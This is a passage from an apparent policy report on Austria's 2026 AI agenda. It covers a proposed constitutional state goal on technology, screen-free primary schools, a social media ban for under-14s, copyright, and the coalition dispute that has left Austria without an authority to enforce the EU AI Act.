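IV reports a considerable shortage of AI specialists. It wants much more retraining, AI skills taught at every level of education, support for women in technical jobs and more targeted recruitment abroad. Meanwhile, the government has cut back one way of paying for long courses. It abolished paid educational leave in 2025, partly because it had become expensive, and introduced a stricter replacement in 2026 with a budget of 150 million euros a year. A metalworker who wants to learn to program robots may now find it harder to get months off.

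The employers want regulation to leave room for experimentation. WKÖ believes excessive rules slow innovation. IV agrees that people should have final responsibility in particularly sensitive areas, but asks for a balanced and reliable framework.

The ÖGB and the Chamber of Labour (AK), to which most employees belong by law, have long demanded that employees have a say when companies introduce AI. Austrian law already gives them some influence. At the pump station, a camera that films only the housing causes few problems. If it also recorded how fast a worker cleared each fault, and this monitoring affected her human dignity, the company would need the works council's consent. Companies without a works council, which are common among small firms, would need the consent of each employee concerned.

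## The agenda on the constitution, children and culture

Fields 12 to 15 belong to the agenda's third goal, a humane Austria. In field 12, Pröll proposes making it a state goal in the federal constitution that technological progress must serve people. News.at quoted the agenda's explanation that human dignity, freedom, self-determination and human responsibility remain the standard for what the state does with new technology. The state goal's wording and legal effect are still open.

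The Chancellery refers to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, as Januschewsky noted. Kant's rule is stricter than Pröll's sentence because it forbids treating any person merely as a means, whereas a technology can serve most people well and still treat a few badly. An example is the program that the Austrian employment service AMS developed from 2018. It estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, so that expensive training would go mainly to the middle group. The published model lowered the estimate for women and people over 50 because they had found work less often in the past.

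The AMS could argue that the program served jobseekers as a whole because more training would go where it helped most. A 52-year-old woman with a poor estimate would probably disagree. Pröll's principle supports both positions, so a court could not decide the case on that principle alone. In 2020 the data protection authority stopped the program for lack of a legal basis, and the later court proceedings were also about data protection law.

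### How state goals work

MeinBezirk.at's *Pröll "hat einen Plan"* (2026) lists neutrality, national defence, environmental protection and the protection of ethnic minorities among Austria's existing state goals. Parliament adopted the environmental goal in 1984 and rewrote it in 2013, when it also added animal welfare.

A state goal sets an aim for parliament but lets it choose the means and the pace. Authorities and courts use the goal to interpret unclear laws and weigh competing interests. It can also help the government defend a law. If a company complains that a law restricts its business, the government has to show a public interest, and a state goal is good evidence of one.

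Individuals usually cannot sue on a state goal because it describes a task of the state without specifying who may demand what. Anyone who complains to the Constitutional Court normally has to show that the state violated one of their own rights, such as equality, property or privacy. If a town's chatbot gave a mother bad advice about kindergarten places, she could not sue on the ground that the technology had failed to serve her. If the town refused her child a place and the law allowed an appeal, she could challenge the refusal, and the judges could use the state goal to interpret an unclear rule.

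### The third runway at Vienna airport

The best-known dispute over a state goal concerned a third runway at Vienna airport. The province of Lower Austria approved the runway in 2012, and residents and citizens' groups appealed. The law on environmental impact assessments gave them the right to appeal, which the state goal alone would not have done.

In February 2017 the Federal Administrative Court refused the permit. Under aviation law it had to check whether other public interests stood in the way of the project, and it decided that climate protection did. It expected the runway to raise Austria's greenhouse gas emissions by about two per cent and relied partly on the environmental state goal.

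The Constitutional Court overturned the decision that June. A member of parliament later explained, in a debate published on the parliament's website, Parlament Österreich, that under the ruling the constitutional law on sustainability does not give environmental interests absolute priority. The judges accepted that authorities must consider the state goal when they weigh interests, but said it could not add interests that aviation law did not cover. They also said the lower court should have counted only emissions from take-off and landing, not from whole flights. The airport won because the judges found these errors serious enough to violate its enforceable right to equal treatment. In 2018 the Federal Administrative Court approved the runway with conditions.

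A state goal for technology would probably work similarly. It could matter where a law already requires an authority to weigh public interests, for instance when a city wants to install cameras that analyse people's behaviour. It would matter much less where a law sets precise conditions, because judges cannot replace those conditions with a general principle.

### Symbol or guide

Januschewsky calls the state goal the most elegant part of the agenda because it sounds grand, costs nothing and binds nobody. He adds that it helps no one without an authority to check compliance. Pröll's office told MeinBezirk.at that the clause is also meant to take away people's fear of the technology and show that "we have a plan", which partly supports his criticism. Reassurance is an unusual purpose for a constitutional clause, particularly while the plan is still a draft.

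The runway dispute is evidence that state goals are more than symbolic. The first ruling alarmed business so much that in 2018 the coalition of ÖVP and FPÖ proposed another state goal, for a competitive economy, to counterbalance environmental protection. According to Parlament Österreich, one supporter wanted the two goals to have equal weight to protect jobs.

Members of parliament disagreed then about how useful such clauses are. Parlament Österreich records that one member advised caution, noting that scholars are divided too. Another member, it reports, cited the new railway line between Wels and Salzburg, arguing that courts must be able to weigh the rights of residents near the tracks against the railway's reduction in emissions. A state goal helps by giving courts an interest to consider, although judges still have to decide how much weight to give it.

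Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP considers Pröll's proposal a possible "compass" for state action. Her statement on APA-OTS went considerably further than his principle. She wants people to keep final responsibility for decisions about other people, and those affected to be able to understand, check and contest decisions with far-reaching consequences. These requirements would give courts much more guidance than the word "serve".

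On the morning of the speech, the digital rights group epicenter.works called in *Österreichs KI-Strategie* (2026) for humans to make the final decision and for individuals to have the right to have their cases handled without AI. European data protection law already provides a weaker right, which generally protects people from fully automated decisions with serious consequences. However, national laws can allow exceptions, and the right does not always apply when an official approves a computer's suggestion.

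If a computer rejected someone's application for housing benefit, an individual right would let her demand that an official examine it again. If there were only a state goal, she would need another legal ground for her appeal, though judges might then use the goal to interpret the law in her favour. A right in an ordinary law would therefore help her more, and the coalition could pass one without the opposition.

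The speech contains better material for a legal text. MeinBezirk.at quoted Pröll as saying that limits are necessary where people become data points, nobody wants to take responsibility any more, manipulation undermines freedom, or technology is used against people. The EU AI Act already covers some kinds of manipulation. Responsibility is the most promising of the four for Austrian law, because parliament could require every authority to name an official responsible for each AI system it uses.

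### Two thirds of the National Council

A constitutional change needs two thirds of the votes cast in the National Council, the directly elected chamber of parliament, with at least half of its members present. If all 183 members vote, Pröll needs 122 votes. The table uses the seats the parties won in the September 2024 election.

| Votes in favour | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ÖVP (51), SPÖ (41) and NEOS (18) | 110 | 60.1% |
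| Coalition and Greens (16) | 126 | 68.9% |
| Coalition and FPÖ (57) | 167 | 91.3% |

The coalition is 12 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needs to change the constitution. Either opposition party could supply them, but with the Greens the margin would be only four votes. The Federal Council, which represents the provinces, can usually only delay a constitutional change. It would have to approve the change by two thirds if it reduced the provinces' powers, which a general principle about technology is unlikely to do.

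A third of the members of either chamber can also demand a referendum. In the National Council that means 61 members, and the FPÖ has 57, so it would need four others to force one there.

The 2018 proposal for an economic state goal shows how hard it can be to amend the constitution. ÖVP and FPÖ had 113 seats, three more than today's coalition, and still failed. Opponents also had their own demands, and one member complained in a speech on the Parlament Österreich website that the constitution contained no state goal for employees or social balance. Pröll could face similar demands, even though few people would vote against the idea that technology should serve them.

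The Greens are the more likely partner, because they too want more state control over AI. They have been calling for an AI authority for months and could make it a condition for their votes. The government also needs a two-thirds majority for Projekt X, its plan to let authorities exchange more data, and might negotiate both changes together. This would give the opposition more influence over the legal text than any comment in the public consultation would.

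### The calculator principle

Field 13 is titled "Herzensbildung", literally "education of the heart", an old-fashioned German term for empathy, tact and character. Under its main rule for AI, the "calculator principle", children should develop basic abilities themselves before using AI as a tool, much as they learn to multiply before they get a calculator. Pröll concludes that primary school, which Austrian children attend from about six to ten, should be free of screens.

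The comparison works well for arithmetic. A teacher can test whether a child knows the multiplication tables, and a calculator then saves time without replacing much thought. It is harder to say when someone has learned the basics of writing. A ten-year-old can write a story, a 14-year-old can learn to build an argument, and many adults are still working on it. A chatbot can also do the whole task, from choosing a topic to correcting the punctuation. Schools would therefore have to apply the principle to each skill separately, and a single starting age for AI would not be enough.

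Some old evidence supports the comparison itself. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies on calculators in mathematics lessons. In most school years, average pupils who used calculators in class also became better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was the fourth year, the last year of primary school in Austria, when sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills.

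#### What experiments with AI have found

The experiment closest to Pröll's rule took place at a Turkish high school in 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly a thousand pupils into three groups for four mathematics sessions. All practised and then took an exam without aids. One group practised with only their notes and textbooks, the second could also use an ordinary chatbot, and the third had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer.

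During practice, pupils using the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils using the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the solution, so they did well in practice but learned little.

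The finding supports the idea behind the calculator principle, because pupils who let a machine do the exercise miss the practice. It does not show that pupils must reach a certain age before using AI, because those studied were teenagers, the sessions covered only a small part of the curriculum, and a different design of the same software removed the harm. The model, GPT-4, also got the school exercises right only about half the time. Today's models rarely get such exercises wrong, so errors would do less damage now, but copying is more tempting.

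*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a better result from a World Bank experiment in Nigeria. The experiment offered secondary pupils six weeks of afternoon sessions in which they practised English with a chatbot while a teacher guided them. A lottery decided who could take part. Participants scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge about AI, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from additional time with a teacher.

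Neither experiment included children of primary school age. Their results are a good reason not to give pupils an ordinary chatbot for their exercises, and they support using software that makes pupils think, with a teacher in the room. A ban on all screens for six-year-olds is a much broader measure. The education ministry could test it fairly cheaply by having some primary schools go without screens for two years and comparing their pupils' reading and arithmetic with that of pupils at similar schools.

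### A primary school without screens

Pröll cannot introduce the screen-free primary school himself, because the education ministry, which NEOS holds, issues the curricula. The current primary school curriculum includes media education and basic computing as themes across several subjects, so a strict rule would mean teaching them on paper or rewriting the curriculum.

Children could learn on paper, without any devices, why a computer that learns from examples makes mistakes. A class could draw 20 cats and 20 dogs, write down rules for telling them apart, and try the rules on new drawings from the class next door. Some rules would fail, perhaps because every cat in the first set had pointed ears. A blind child who reads with a computer would still need an exception, as would others who depend on technology to take part.

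The coalition partners may want children to start using devices earlier. A motion on NEOS's platform for party proposals calls for digital education from primary school, with creative and playful methods. According to Parlament Österreich, a speaker in the Federal Council whom the SPÖ applauded considered secondary school rather late to start and wanted children to learn what digital media are from kindergarten on. Another speech on Parlament Österreich described the Social Democrats' position as screen-free up to the age of three, a cutoff several years below Pröll's, followed by protection and skills suited to a child's age.

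All three parties agree that distraction is a problem. The government's first measure in education was a ban on mobile phones in schools, which since May 2025 has applied to pupils up to the eighth year. In a debate on Parlament Österreich, a speaker defended the ban by citing pupils' attention and basic skills, but said that such bans had to come with more teaching of digital skills.

The government has already planned that teaching for older pupils. From the school year 2027/28, the upper years of academic secondary schools are to have more lessons on media, democracy and AI, and fewer in Latin, according to The International's *Austria Agrees on Social Media Ban for Under-14s*. A speaker told the Federal Council on 16 July that computer science is to become "Informatics and AI" and "Media and Democracy" a separate subject (Parlament Österreich, 2026). Screen-free primary schools, the existing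 digital lessons for 10- to 14-year-olds and these upper-year lessons would together make a sensible sequence.

Children will use AI before their schools introduce it, though. Another speaker in the same sitting described pupils who let a chatbot summarise texts, explain physics again or help them prepare for tests (Parlament Österreich, 2026). A school can keep screens out of the classroom, but it has little influence over how a nine-year-old does homework on a parent's phone. The calculator principle therefore depends on parents as much as on teachers, and on homework that is still worth doing when a machine could finish it in seconds.

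### Social media under 14

The government presented its planned ban on social media for children under 14 on 27 March 2026, before the agenda, as part of a package against online addiction and radicalisation. The ban is to cover platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, X and Snapchat, according to heise online's *Austria pulls the emergency brake*. The vice chancellor, Andreas Babler of the SPÖ, pointed to age limits in other areas of life. The Upper Austrian branch of NEOS called the limit right and welcomed the new lessons that came with it (NEOS OÖ, 2026). The ban thus has firmer support in the coalition than the screen-free primary school.

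However, a ban needs a law, not just an agreement between parties, and the coalition can pass one with its simple majority. In a 2026 parliamentary debate, on Parlament Österreich, a speaker was pleased that "we" were still working on the ban. In November, the Chancellery listed it among the agenda's education plans.

EU law makes the drafting difficult. Austria can set a minimum age, but after the EU court's 2023 ruling it cannot simply oblige platforms based elsewhere in the EU, such as TikTok, to enforce it. The Digital Services Act offers a more promising route. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the act recommend reliable age checks where national law sets a minimum age for social media, so an Austrian limit could be enforced partly through European supervision.

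The main change under the ban would be an effective age check. The large platforms already require users to be at least 13, so the new limit would add only one year. Today a ten-year-old can get around the limit by entering a false date of birth. With a digital proof of age, an app on the phone would confirm to the platform that the user is at least 14 without passing on a name or birthday. Adults would have to prove their age too, and children could still borrow an older sibling's account.

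Australia has had a minimum age of 16 for social media since December 2025, and platforms there closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. One child can have several accounts and open new ones, so this number does not show how many children stopped using social media.

The research on harm is less clear than the political agreement. In his talk *Lebenswelten Jugendlicher und Digitalisierung* at Vienna's university college of teacher education, Himpsl-Gutermann (2025) listed well-documented risks, including anxiety, poor sleep, addictive behaviour, bullying and grooming, but also noted that studies combining many earlier results find very small and mixed effects. Both can be true, because an average over all teenagers hides the few whom social media harms badly. A general ban would protect some of them but would also take something harmless or useful away from many others.

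*Kinderrechte im digitalen Zeitalter* (2026), by Austria's ombuds offices for children and young people (Kinder- und Jugendanwaltschaften Österreichs), names the right to protection, but also the rights to information and free expression, participation, privacy, leisure and play. Several children's rights have been constitutional law in Austria since 2011 and, unlike a state goal, are enforceable. If a 13-year-old challenged the ban, the government would have to show that a milder measure, such as switching off endless scrolling for minors, would not protect children well enough.

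### More time for people

Field 14 is titled "More time for people". In the agenda's introduction, the Bundeskanzleramt hopes that relief from routine tasks will leave more time for work that requires human abilities. Pröll added in his speech that people should be free to go without digital technology at times. For public services, this would mean keeping a counter or a telephone line open for people who do not want to use a chatbot.

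Whether patients or pupils get the time that AI saves depends on staffing. Suppose a hospital ward has 16 nurses, and software that writes up their notes saves each of them half an hour per shift. Together they save eight hours, or one full shift. The hospital can let every nurse spend 30 more minutes with patients, or it can manage with 15 nurses and save a salary. Hospitals are short of both money and staff, so the second option will be tempting. The national AI strategy could deal with this by tying public money for such software to minimum staffing levels, but the software would then save hospitals less.

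### Art, culture and media

Field 15 promises to protect creative work in art, culture and the media. Austria can only do part of this alone, because the EU sets the main rules on copyright and AI. Under the usual reading of a 2019 directive, companies may copy lawfully accessible works to train AI unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. Makers of general-purpose models must respect these objections and publish a summary of their training data.

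This is of limited use to a composer in Graz with 200 songs online. She would have to make sure that each platform attaches her objection to her music, and the objection would not remove her songs from already trained models. If she does not object, the law does not entitle her to payment. In November 2025 a Munich court strengthened songwriters' position when it ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised and could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. That reasoning would not apply to a model that had learned only the style of the songs, since copyright does not protect style.

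Newspapers also risk becoming less visible if they refuse chatbots access to their articles, because the chatbots may use other sources. If they allow access, a chatbot can summarise an article so well that readers no longer visit the page with the advertisements. Austria could support joint negotiations, in which a collecting society licenses the work of many authors or publishers at once and distributes the money. A single regional paper has little to offer a company like OpenAI or Google, but a large German-language archive might be worth paying for.

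The next decisions will probably come from Brussels. In the draft *Eckpunktepapier FORTSCHRITTSAGENDA KULTUR + KI*, the office of Kulturstaatsminister Weimer in Berlin notes that the Commission has announced an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors for the first quarter of 2027. On 1 December 2026, members of the European Parliament recommended that this strategy put human creativity first (Schlinger, 2026, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). The vote was 21 in favour with three abstentions, which suggests a committee vote rather than one by the full parliament. In Vienna, Babler's SPÖ-led culture and media ministry is responsible for most of this field, so he will have more influence over Austria's position than Pröll.

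## The missing authority for the EU AI Act, August 2025 to December 2026

Austria must enforce the EU AI Act, whereas most of the agenda's proposals are optional. But the agenda omits enforcement, as Januschewsky pointed out the day after Pröll's speech. By then Austria was already more than 15 months late with this task.

### What each member state has to set up

Every member state needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A single body may do both jobs.

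A market surveillance authority deals with AI systems already on sale or in use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely, demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. It also accepts complaints.

A notifying authority approves and monitors the testing bodies that assess whether AI systems meet the rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Some high-risk systems need such an assessment before they go on sale. An Austrian testing company cannot get this approval at home until the authority exists, so a medical device maker in Styria may have to pay a testing body abroad.

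The European Commission's *Article 70*, the official text as amended in 2026, also requires the authorities to work independently and have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Each state must review the authorities' resources every year and choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. The text still includes the deadline of 2 August 2025.

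Member states write their own rules on penalties within limits set by the EU. activeMind.legal gives the maximum fine for banned practices as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* gives 15 million euros or 3 per cent for most other breaches. In each case, the cap is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. A group with a turnover of two billion euros could therefore be fined up to 60 million euros for an unlabelled deepfake, and a shop with a turnover of one million euros up to 30,000.

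### What Brussels enforces itself

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, it is also solely responsible for AI systems built by the provider of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X. National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions, including AI used in critical infrastructure and the courts.

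This means Austria does not have to supervise the providers of the best-known chatbots, but it is still responsible for companies that use them. If a travel agency in Linz publishes an unlabelled fake video made with ChatGPT, the European Commission is responsible for supervising OpenAI's software, but supervising the travel agency falls to an Austrian authority that does not exist.

The missing authority also limits what Austria can do in Brussels. A national authority that has good reason to suspect one of these providers can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The request must go through the country's single point of contact, which Austria lacks. The AI Office must also notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

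### The dates after the amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the dates for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026).

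| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First bans, for example on manipulative AI |
| August 2025 | Deadline for national authorities and penalty rules; duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| December 2026 | Ban on nudifier apps |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment (previously August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

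According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Countries that were late to set up an authority, such as Austria, therefore helped cause the postponement.

The new dates weaken one of the Greens' complaints. According to APA-OTS, Zorba objected on 28 October that nobody in Austria was checking high-risk systems, but most of the duties for these systems do not apply for another year. His criticism holds for the banned practices and the transparency duties, which apply now.

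### Promises since the summer of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Pröll admitted to the newspaper *Salzburger Nachrichten* that Austria was late. He promised a solution by the end of the summer and an authority that would start work in the autumn. The data protection authority called Austria "säumig" (in default) in its first newsletter of 2026. Both statements come secondhand from Januschewsky's blog, but the delay itself is undisputed.

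At the end of July 2026 there was still no bill, and nobody knew when its public review would begin. The Greens blamed a year of quarrelling over who would be responsible. They argued that the government only had to give the AI Service Desk the necessary powers and resources. Their argument is partly convincing, because the desk already knows the law and the companies. But the desk is an advisory office, and it would still need rules on investigations, penalties and appeals before it could fine anyone. The Greens also have an interest in this account, since they were in government when Austria created the desk and when the AI Act entered into force.

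In the autumn, Pröll's office told the human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch that a draft of the implementing law was "in political coordination" and that it would not give a date because talks were continuing (SOS Mitmensch, 2026). So the coalition had not yet agreed on the text officials had written. On 1 December the Greens were still calling on the government to present a bill.

### The labelling duties of Article 50

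The day before the transparency duties took effect in August, the Chancellery summarised them in a press release on APA-OTS:

- Chatbots and other systems that communicate directly with people must make clear that they are AI.
- Providers of generative AI must mark artificial sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read, for example with a watermark.
- Anyone who uses AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must inform the people concerned.
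- Anyone who uses AI to produce deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, must disclose this.

A Tech Jack Solutions timeline of the political agreement reached in May also listed a grace period under Article 50 that ended on 2 December. It gave providers of existing generators more time to add the technical marks but did not cover the disclosure of deepfakes.

The rules require a label for only some uses of AI. A hotel in Tyrol can use a chatbot to polish its invoices and emails without telling anyone. If it uses AI to make a realistic video in which a famous skier recommends its sauna, it must disclose that the video is artificial. It also needs the skier's consent, because Austrian law protects people's control over their own image.

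Companies that want to comply can get German-language information and graphics from the AI Service Desk, and the European Commission published guidelines in July. However, companies cannot get a ruling from an Austrian authority in doubtful cases.

The Chancellery has developed its own label for AI in the federal administration and first used it for the chatbot ida. An information button shows one of four categories, based on how independently the system acts and how strongly its results can affect people. The Chancellery also plans a small, independent office to advise ministries on these labels. It would make the labels more consistent, but it would not be a market surveillance authority.

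Zorba considers it particularly serious that the government is introducing GovGPT and AI in the electronic filing system while no independent body checks them. Most of what these tools do, such as summarising files, probably does not count as high-risk, so few duties apply. But at present only the government assesses whether its own software is high-risk. The implementing law will also have to settle whether the authority may fine public bodies, because the EU leaves this to each country. Austrian data protection law exempts public bodies from fines.

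### SOS Mitmensch tries to complain

In early October 2026, SOS Mitmensch wanted to file a complaint about deepfakes that violated the labelling rules. The AI Service Desk replied that Austria was behind with the law and had no complaints office. The organisation made this public on the morning of Pröll's speech. Its spokesman, Alexander Pollak, argued that the lack of enforcement encourages manipulation and incitement.

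Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority, so SOS Mitmensch could do so without being a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision.

Suppose an Austrian association had published a realistic AI video of a riot that never took place. A working authority would check whether viewers could mistake the scene for a real one, then establish who made the video and with which software. If the association had made it, the authority could fine the association and order it to label the video. If the software had not added a machine-readable mark, the authority could refer that part of the case to the AI Office or to the country responsible for the provider. The AI Service Desk can only explain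 these steps, as it has no power to take them.

SOS Mitmensch somewhat overstates the ban when it says that any distribution of insufficiently labelled deepfakes has been illegal since August. The duty to disclose applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally, not to a private individual who makes a fake for fun or someone who shares another person's video. An authority would also struggle to find the people behind anonymous accounts. It could therefore deal with only some of the fakes that worry SOS Mitmensch, though these would include those from companies, parties and associations.

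The AI Office already has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises, PPC Land reported in August. Complainants must give their names, and the office can pass a case to a national authority if they consent. SOS Mitmensch could use the form if a large platform's own image generator produced unmarked fakes. The association with the riot video is outside the AI Office's remit.

Even after the authority opens, it probably cannot fine anyone for a deepfake they published this autumn. Austrian authorities may punish an offence only if the law already provided for a penalty at the time, and the AI Act's fines depend on national rules that Austria has not passed. The authority could still order the publisher to label the video if it remains online.

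### The ban on nudifier apps

A nudifier app turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude picture. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers selling, commissioning and using such systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

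The amendment's preamble gives the details. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system designed to make such pictures. The provider of a general image generator also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such pictures with it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as adding filters or training the model to refuse. Users who deliberately make such pictures break the ban too. It covers realistic depictions of identifiable people but not obvious cartoons.

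The ban on use does not cover everyone who misuses these apps, because the Act's general definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes people who act for purely personal reasons. The company that offers such an app violates the AI Act, but a 16-year-old who uses a nudification app on a classmate probably does not, although he may well violate other laws.

Austria had no authority to pursue that company when the ban took effect. Grüne (2026) counted Austria among three member states without a basis for enforcement. Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared the situation to a speed limit without speed cameras. Tabloid coverage, such as Heute's *Nacktbild-Apps verboten* (2026), also led with the missing authority.

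A day after the ban began, nine out of ten nudifier sites were still online, according to Heute's *Trotz Verbot* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but if the Greens' count is right, most of the sites stayed up even though 24 countries already had a basis for enforcement. Many providers are outside the EU and can ignore letters from an Austrian authority. As a last resort, EU market surveillance law lets authorities have access to a website restricted, but this requires an authority with staff and a legal procedure. An Austrian authority would therefore help most if it worked with those of other countries.

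### What people can do under other laws

Under Recital 170 of the AI Act, the right to complain exists alongside other remedies in EU and national law. In Austria, these remedies are quite extensive when a deepfake shows a real person.

| Problem | Where to turn | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A fake nude picture of an adult | Civil court; police in some cases | Removal, damages, possibly prosecution |
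| A realistic artificial sexual image of a child | Police | Prosecution |
| A company processes someone's photo or voice unlawfully | Data protection authority | Order to stop, fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of turnover |
| An illegal picture on a platform | The platform, then the media authority KommAustria | Examination of the report, removal |
| A business misleads its customers with AI | Competitors or consumer organisations, in a civil court | Order to stop |

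A civil court is often the fastest way to get fake nude pictures taken down. Since 2021, Austrian courts have not needed to hold a hearing before ordering the removal of online content that seriously violates someone's dignity, if the case is clear enough. The criminal law has gaps because lawmakers wrote some offences with real photographs in mind. An EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise producing and publishing manipulated intimate pictures without consent.

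Companies should also take the data protection authority seriously. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that, in Germany, data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI than the new AI regulator does. This is probably also true in Austria, since most business uses of AI involve information about customers or staff.

These remedies mostly depend on someone suing over their own rights. The skier in the hotel video can do that, but the invented riot may not show any real person, so a court might never hear the case. The AI Act also covers such a video, but SOS Mitmensch cannot simply go to court over it and needs a market surveillance authority to act.

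### The dispute in the coalition

Pröll explained the delay on 21 November in an interview on the public radio station Ö1. According to APA-OTS, he said that the coalition was in the final stages of intensive negotiations and that he was confident of setting up an AI complaints office by the end of the year. People would be able to complain there about missing labels, for example. He said that the government programme provided for the office and that it would have existed long ago if it had been up to him, but that the coalition partners had disagreed about its basic structure.

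His main condition is that there be no duplicate bodies. He argued that AI affects every area of life, and he did not want hundreds of authorities that could not agree on who was responsible. The concern is reasonable, as CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* also warns that the decentralised system could fragment the rules.

Ines Holzegger, the digital spokeswoman of NEOS, welcomed the movement in the negotiations and called for a single, modern authority that would combine the main digital powers and serve as a one-stop shop. A small company could then take questions about data, platforms and AI to the same office.

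The EU AI Act limits such a merger. Banks' high-risk systems normally fall under the financial regulator, and countries must put sensitive uses by the police, border authorities and courts under their data protection authority or an equally independent body. Austria could give the public a single contact office that passes cases on to the responsible authority. Putting all powers into one institution would be a much larger reform, which would also affect the data protection authority and KommAustria.

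The SPÖ's position is the least clear. APA-OTS quoted a reaction to the interview from NEOS but none from the SPÖ. The opposition Greens addressed their appeal of 1 December to both Pröll and Vice Chancellor Babler, so they evidently hold the SPÖ partly responsible. As media minister, Babler has an interest in any plan that builds on the AI Service Desk, because the desk belongs to the broadcasting regulator.

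Pröll wants to avoid duplication and NEOS wants one authority, which are compatible aims on paper. The remaining conflict may well be about which ministry prepares the law, pays for the authority and proposes its head. The Grüne, an opposition party, described it as "Postenpolitik", politics over who gets the jobs. That interpretation would explain why three parties with fairly similar public aims have taken so long.

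An ordinary majority can create an authority by law and exempt it from ministers' instructions, because EU law requires that independence. Unlike the state goal, this law therefore does not need opposition votes.

### Would a complaints office be enough?

The Act requires Austria to give somebody the power to demand documents from a company, order it to change a system and impose a fine. An office that only received complaints would solve SOS Mitmensch's first problem by giving it somewhere to send its evidence, but would not meet these requirements. Austria also needs a notifying authority, a single point of contact and a law on penalties. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the Act's amended text, confirms that member states must set the penalty rules themselves.

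Pröll may mean more than a complaints office. In the same interview he spoke of "die Behörde" (the authority), and his office calls the draft an implementing law. The name matters little if the law contains the necessary powers. Zorba wants parliament to pass the law before the end of 2026 and to guarantee the authority's independence, staff and budget.

There is very little time to pass a full law by the end of the year. Pröll's interview came only 40 days before 31 December, and ministries are supposed to allow about six weeks for the public review of a draft bill. After the review, the bill has to pass the Council of Ministers and both chambers of parliament. The coalition can shorten the review, or skip it by having its members of parliament introduce the bill. Otherwise, it can at most agree on a draft by New Year.

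Even after the law passes, the authority will need time to hire people. Building on the AI Service Desk would be quicker than starting from nothing. The authority could sensibly begin with complaints about labels and banned practices, where the rules already apply, and add specialists in high-risk systems before December 2027.

### Other late countries and the Commission's options

Austria was one of many member states that missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule one week before it. In April 2026, the European Commission listed single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those choices still awaited final adoption. A country with an empty entry could still have taken action. Denmark's entry was empty, for example, although it had passed a law on its authorities in 2025.

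The eight countries had chosen different kinds of authority. Lithuania and Slovenia picked their communications regulators, which is close to what the Greens propose for Austria. Latvia chose its consumer protection centre and Italy its cybersecurity agency, while Spain has an agency specifically for AI.

Germany is the most useful comparison. Zorba said in October that Germany had settled its supervision long ago, but the upper house did not clear the law until July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. The association of testing companies welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecoms, and urged the agency to build capacity quickly. Germany was almost a year late, so Austria was not alone in being late, but the German case shows that a coalition in a federal country can agree on a lead authority.

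The European Commission says it may open infringement proceedings against a country that misses the deadline. It would first send a formal letter, and Austria would usually have two months to reply. The Commission could then send a second, more detailed demand, and after that take Austria to the EU Court of Justice.

Fines would be a long way off. The AI Act is a regulation, and the Court's power to impose fines in its first judgment applies when a country has failed to report how it transposed a directive. The Commission would normally have to win one case, wait to see whether Austria complied, and then bring another. The government could end the proceedings at any point by naming its authorities. The threat of a fine therefore puts little pressure on the coalition this winter, and the complaints from companies, victims and the opposition probably put more.

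## Reactions, public consultation and the timetable to 2027

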